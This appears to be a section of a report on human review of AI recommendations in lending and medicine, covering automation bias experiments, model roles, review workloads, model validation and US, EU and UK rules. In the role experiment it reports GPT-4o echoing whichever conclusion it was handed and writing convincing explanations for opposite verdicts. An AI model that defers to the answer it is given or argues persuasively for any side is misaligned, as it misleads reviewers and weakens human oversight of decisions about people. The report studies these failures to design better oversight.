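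## Human review, independent validation and regulation

A person who reviews a recommendation before it takes effect can prevent a bad decision that good records would only let an auditor explain later. But the reviewer has to notice that the recommendation is wrong, and experiments suggest that reviewers often don't.

### Why reviewers miss wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong:

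| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but wrong advice still misled the best group more often than not.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Since the errors affected only half of their cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had been trained in using AI, so training alone doesn't stop wrong advice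 from misleading them.

Better models won't necessarily solve it either. If a model is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who reads 40 recommendations a day sees less than one error a day on average, and accepting a recommendation without checking it almost always turns out fine. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

A lender therefore shouldn't assume a high catch rate. For an agent whose actions a person approves, the earlier test plan assumed that the reviewer catches 90% of errors. If the reviewer catches only 45%, the lender needs five and a half times as many clean test cases.

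An organization can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting some among the real ones and removing the planted ones before they take effect. If reviewers catch 27 of 60, the catch rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32–58%.

### Seventeen ways to divide the work

What a reviewer has to check depends on what the model contributes. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions that involve both people and language models, and identified 17 roles for the model. In 48 of the papers, the model had at least two. The roles fall roughly into six groups (the grouping and the loan examples are not from the paper):

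| What the model does | Roles in the study | Example for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | Predictive model, persona, second opinion, judge, criteria applicator | "Refuse" |
| Informs or explains | Communicator, explainer, knowledge checker | Puts the reasons for a refusal into words |
| Widens the discussion | Alternative perspectives, counterargument, minority opinion | Argues for approval when the underwriter wants to refuse |
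| Guides a person's reasoning | Decision scaffolder, implicit reasoner | Lists what to check but gives no answer |
| Combines or adapts views | Consensus generator, user aligner | Summarizes where two underwriters agree |
| Prepares the material | Data processor, formalizer | Extracts the income from a payslip |

The researchers tested whether the role changes the answer by having GPT-4o look for signs of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in 100 radiology reports from Stanford. Half of the patients had one. The researchers had excluded reports containing any form of the word "embolism", which left the less obvious cases. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% across the roles, although the model, the reports and the temperature of zero stayed the same. Both extremes came from the "judge" role, in which GPT-4o had to say whether another AI model's prediction was accurate. It was right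 in 95% of cases when that prediction was always "positive" and in 87% when it was always "negative".

In the "second opinion" role, the prompt included a conclusion attributed to a doctor. GPT-4o missed ten of the 50 real clots when that conclusion was "no clot" and five when it was "clot". On six reports, it agreed with whichever conclusion it was given. The paper's table of agreement rates appears to have the two second-opinion figures swapped, but its text and accuracy results fit this account. A hospital or lender that wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave the first opinion out of the prompt.

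GPT-4o could also explain opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One report mentioned a small defect in an artery. The model called the defect "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" when asked to explain a positive prediction, but wrote that it might not be enough for a definite diagnosis when asked to explain a negative one. A reviewer who reads only the explanation could find either one convincing. In other cases, the model pointed out the error in the prediction, but reviewers can't rely on it to do so.

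The experiment covers one older model and one medical task, and no doctors took part. It shows that a role can change the advice, but doesn't show which role leads to the best decisions. Some of the reviewed papers did test people, with mixed results. Chappidi and colleagues report that Si and colleagues found that showing explanations for every possible answer made people rely less on wrong explanations, but the model often argued poorly for the alternatives. Bo and colleagues tested an assistant that gave guidance without stating the answer, and people often ignored it completely, even when it could have helped. Chiang and colleagues found that having a language model argue against an AI system's recommendation could improve a group's accuracy.

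### Deciding first, sampling or approving every case

A lender can have an underwriter approve every recommendation, decide each case before seeing the recommendation, or review only a random sample. Suppose it receives 20,000 applications a year and the model gives wrong advice on 2% of them, or 400. Suppose also that checking a recommendation takes six minutes and deciding a case from the file takes 15. An underwriter who has seen the advice catches 45% of the errors, and one who decides first catches 80%. (All of these figures are invented, although the 45% is close to the result for the most experienced radiologists.)

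| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Hours a year | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every recommendation | 20,000 | 2,000 | 180 |
| Decide first, then compare | 20,000 | 5,000 | 320 |
| Decide first on a random 5% | 1,000 | 250 | 16 |

Having the underwriter decide before seeing the model's advice works better because the advice can't influence the first judgment. But it takes nearly three full-time people instead of just over one. If the underwriter wrongly disagrees in 3% of the cases where the model is right, a second person has about 900 disagreements to settle in total, which takes another 230 hours at 15 minutes each. Each additional error found then takes about 23 hours. That is a lot of work for a missing field in an internal note but may be justified for a wrongly refused mortgage. The lender also loses most of the time it hoped to save, since the underwriter still reads every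 file.

Sampling is meant to measure how often the model is wrong and to find faults that affect many cases. It prevents few errors, and none if the review comes after the decision. A fault that affects 20 applications has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in a 5% sample, and one that affects 60 has a 95% chance. The underwriter still has to recognize the fault. Some faults, such as a bias against applicants from certain neighborhoods, become visible only when someone compares many files.

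The lender could combine the arrangements by having underwriters decide first on large loans, borderline scores and a random sample of the rest. The sample should be random because if the model selects the cases for review, it will leave out those where it is confident but wrong.

### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

An arrangement that works at launch can fail as the volume rises. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Over the study period, review changed as follows:

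| Share of code changes with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

The growing volume of changes, which left less time for each one, is a more likely explanation than carelessness about AI-written code in particular. He et al. compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes labeled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others, and received about 9% more comments.

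The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals miss faults that nobody has noticed, and the data come from a single company with generous AI budgets. A lender would have an even weaker signal, since the results of its decisions appear late or never.

Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, and the median gap between these and AI-assisted changes was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

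If the same thing happened at the lender that approves every recommendation, it would have 60,000 applications and 3,000 reviewer hours, or three minutes per case instead of six. Its procedure would still require human approval of every loan. The lender should therefore cap the number of cases per reviewer and let applications wait once reviewers reach the cap. He and colleagues also recommend setting targets for how thorough reviews are, deciding in advance what may skip human review, and monitoring what people no longer look at.

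### Independent validation

Banks use independent validation to check whether a credit model is sound, because reviewing individual loans won't show this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued by three US banking agencies, describes the central idea of validation as "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get the model changed. A validator who discovers that one of the model's features counts collections calls has the expertise and independence, but lacks the standing if the head of lending can overrule them.

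Validation has three main parts. This is how they could apply to a feature and a scenario that a language model proposed:

| Part | Debt to income including the new loan | Regional unemployment doubling to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: does the design make sense? | Why should it predict repayment? Does the code use the same reference interest rate for everyone? | Does the story explain the numbers? Do interest rates and inflation fit it? |
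| Outcomes analysis: do results match reality? | Does the gain hold up on later loans? | Not possible for an imagined recession, but the loss model can be compared with past ones |
| Ongoing monitoring: does it still work? | Is the reference rate still realistic? Are more incomes missing? | Has the lender moved into loans that a different crisis would hit harder? |

The validator should ask how many features the language model proposed before the team chose one, because the best of 100 useless features can look good by luck. The team should also be able to explain why the feature should predict repayment without relying on the language model's explanation. If nobody on the team can, the validator has reason to reject the feature even if the code is correct.

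A scenario can't be compared with outcomes, so its conceptual soundness matters more. The validator could list the lender's main risks before reading the model's scenarios, then check whether the scenarios omit any of them. Reading the scenarios first could bias the list, just as seeing advice before deciding can bias a decision.

The validator can use a different language model from the one that proposed the feature to help think of objections, but a person has to decide which ones matter and insist on changes.

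### What US guidance covers

The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve had used since 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

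The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies write that they won't criticize a bank for not complying with it. They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software that uses no such theory. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". However, they expect a bank's risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

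The agencies don't discuss a credit model that a language model helped to build. The following answers for the loan example are inferences from their definitions:

| Part of the system | In scope of SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical scoring model | Yes | It estimates risk from data |
| Feature that a language model proposed | Yes, as part of the scoring model | Validation covers the model's inputs and design |
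| Language model that proposed the feature | No | It is generative AI |
| Language model that reads payslips | No | It is generative AI, but the quality of its figures matters to the scoring model |
| Loss model for the recession scenario | Yes | It estimates losses from economic data |
| Language model that decides on loans | No | It is generative AI |

A lender therefore still has to validate a scoring model when a language model designed part of it. Oddly, as the last row shows, replacing the scoring model with a language model that makes the decision would take the decision out of the guidance's scope, even though the decision would be harder to check. The laws on discrimination and refusal notices would still apply.

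The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice about the same guidance, states that the three agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". There seem to be no news reports of such a request as of early December 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) is about a separate consultation, on how banks manage outside suppliers.

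The OCC has addressed part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November 4 bulletin announcing a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence, and the term doesn't mean that the systems surpass people. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, and the uses it lists include credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

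The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. This is consistent with judging a role by what the system can do in it and whether anyone can undo those actions.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) summarizes the framework's two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Monitoring would be little help with an agent that pays out loans within seconds, unless the payments were delayed long enough for someone to stop them.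 Morrison Foerster, a law firm, also notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, though it indicates what examiners may ask about.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September 2026. Examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). A bank that has not written down who checks a model and how may therefore have a problem, even though no rule specifies the answer.

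### Rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has binding requirements. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. For high-risk systems, it requires:

- **Logging (Article 12):** the system must be able to record events automatically. Users of the system generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
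- **Human oversight (Article 14):** people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article names automation bias as something they must remain aware of. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Accuracy (Article 15):** the system must be appropriately accurate and robust and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

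The Act as passed applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should confirm the date in force before planning around it.

Chappidi and colleagues point out that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation concerns fully automated decisions, and that automation bias can make a system fully automated in practice even if it has a human reviewer. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender may therefore still fall under Article 22 if it adds an underwriter who accepts every score.

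The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. Under its statement SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, so a language model that produces a written recommendation could count as a model. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions.

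### Requirements that vendors add

Companies that sell compliance products and advice sometimes describe these rules as stricter or more specific than they are, for example on determinism. SR 26-2 mentions determinism only when excluding rule-based software from the definition of a model, and it doesn't require identical outputs. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework treats non-determinism as one of several factors that may affect how a bank validates a system. The EU's requirement to perform consistently concerns accuracy and robustness, and the Act doesn't require every run to produce the same text. The IBM study was therefore not applying a standard from any of these texts when it classified GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant because its outputs varied.

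Other claims also differ from the original:

| Claim | Where it appears | What the agencies wrote |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 excludes generative AI partly because its outputs are non-deterministic | *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, an online guide | They call it "novel and rapidly evolving" and give no other reason |
| SR 26-2 extends SR 11-7 to AI and does not replace it | Data Science & Engineering Experts' *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026) | It "supersedes and replaces" SR 11-7 |
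| A team separate from the developers must do the validation | The same template | Validators need enough independence to be objective, but quality depends on rigor, not on the organization chart |

Some of these suggestions are still good practice. A separate validation team makes independence easier to achieve, and deterministic outputs make faults easier to find. But a bank that mistakes these suggestions for legal requirements may spend its budget on making outputs deterministic while its reviewers have only three minutes per loan. If a vendor says the regulator requires a feature, the bank should ask which paragraph contains the requirement before paying for the feature.
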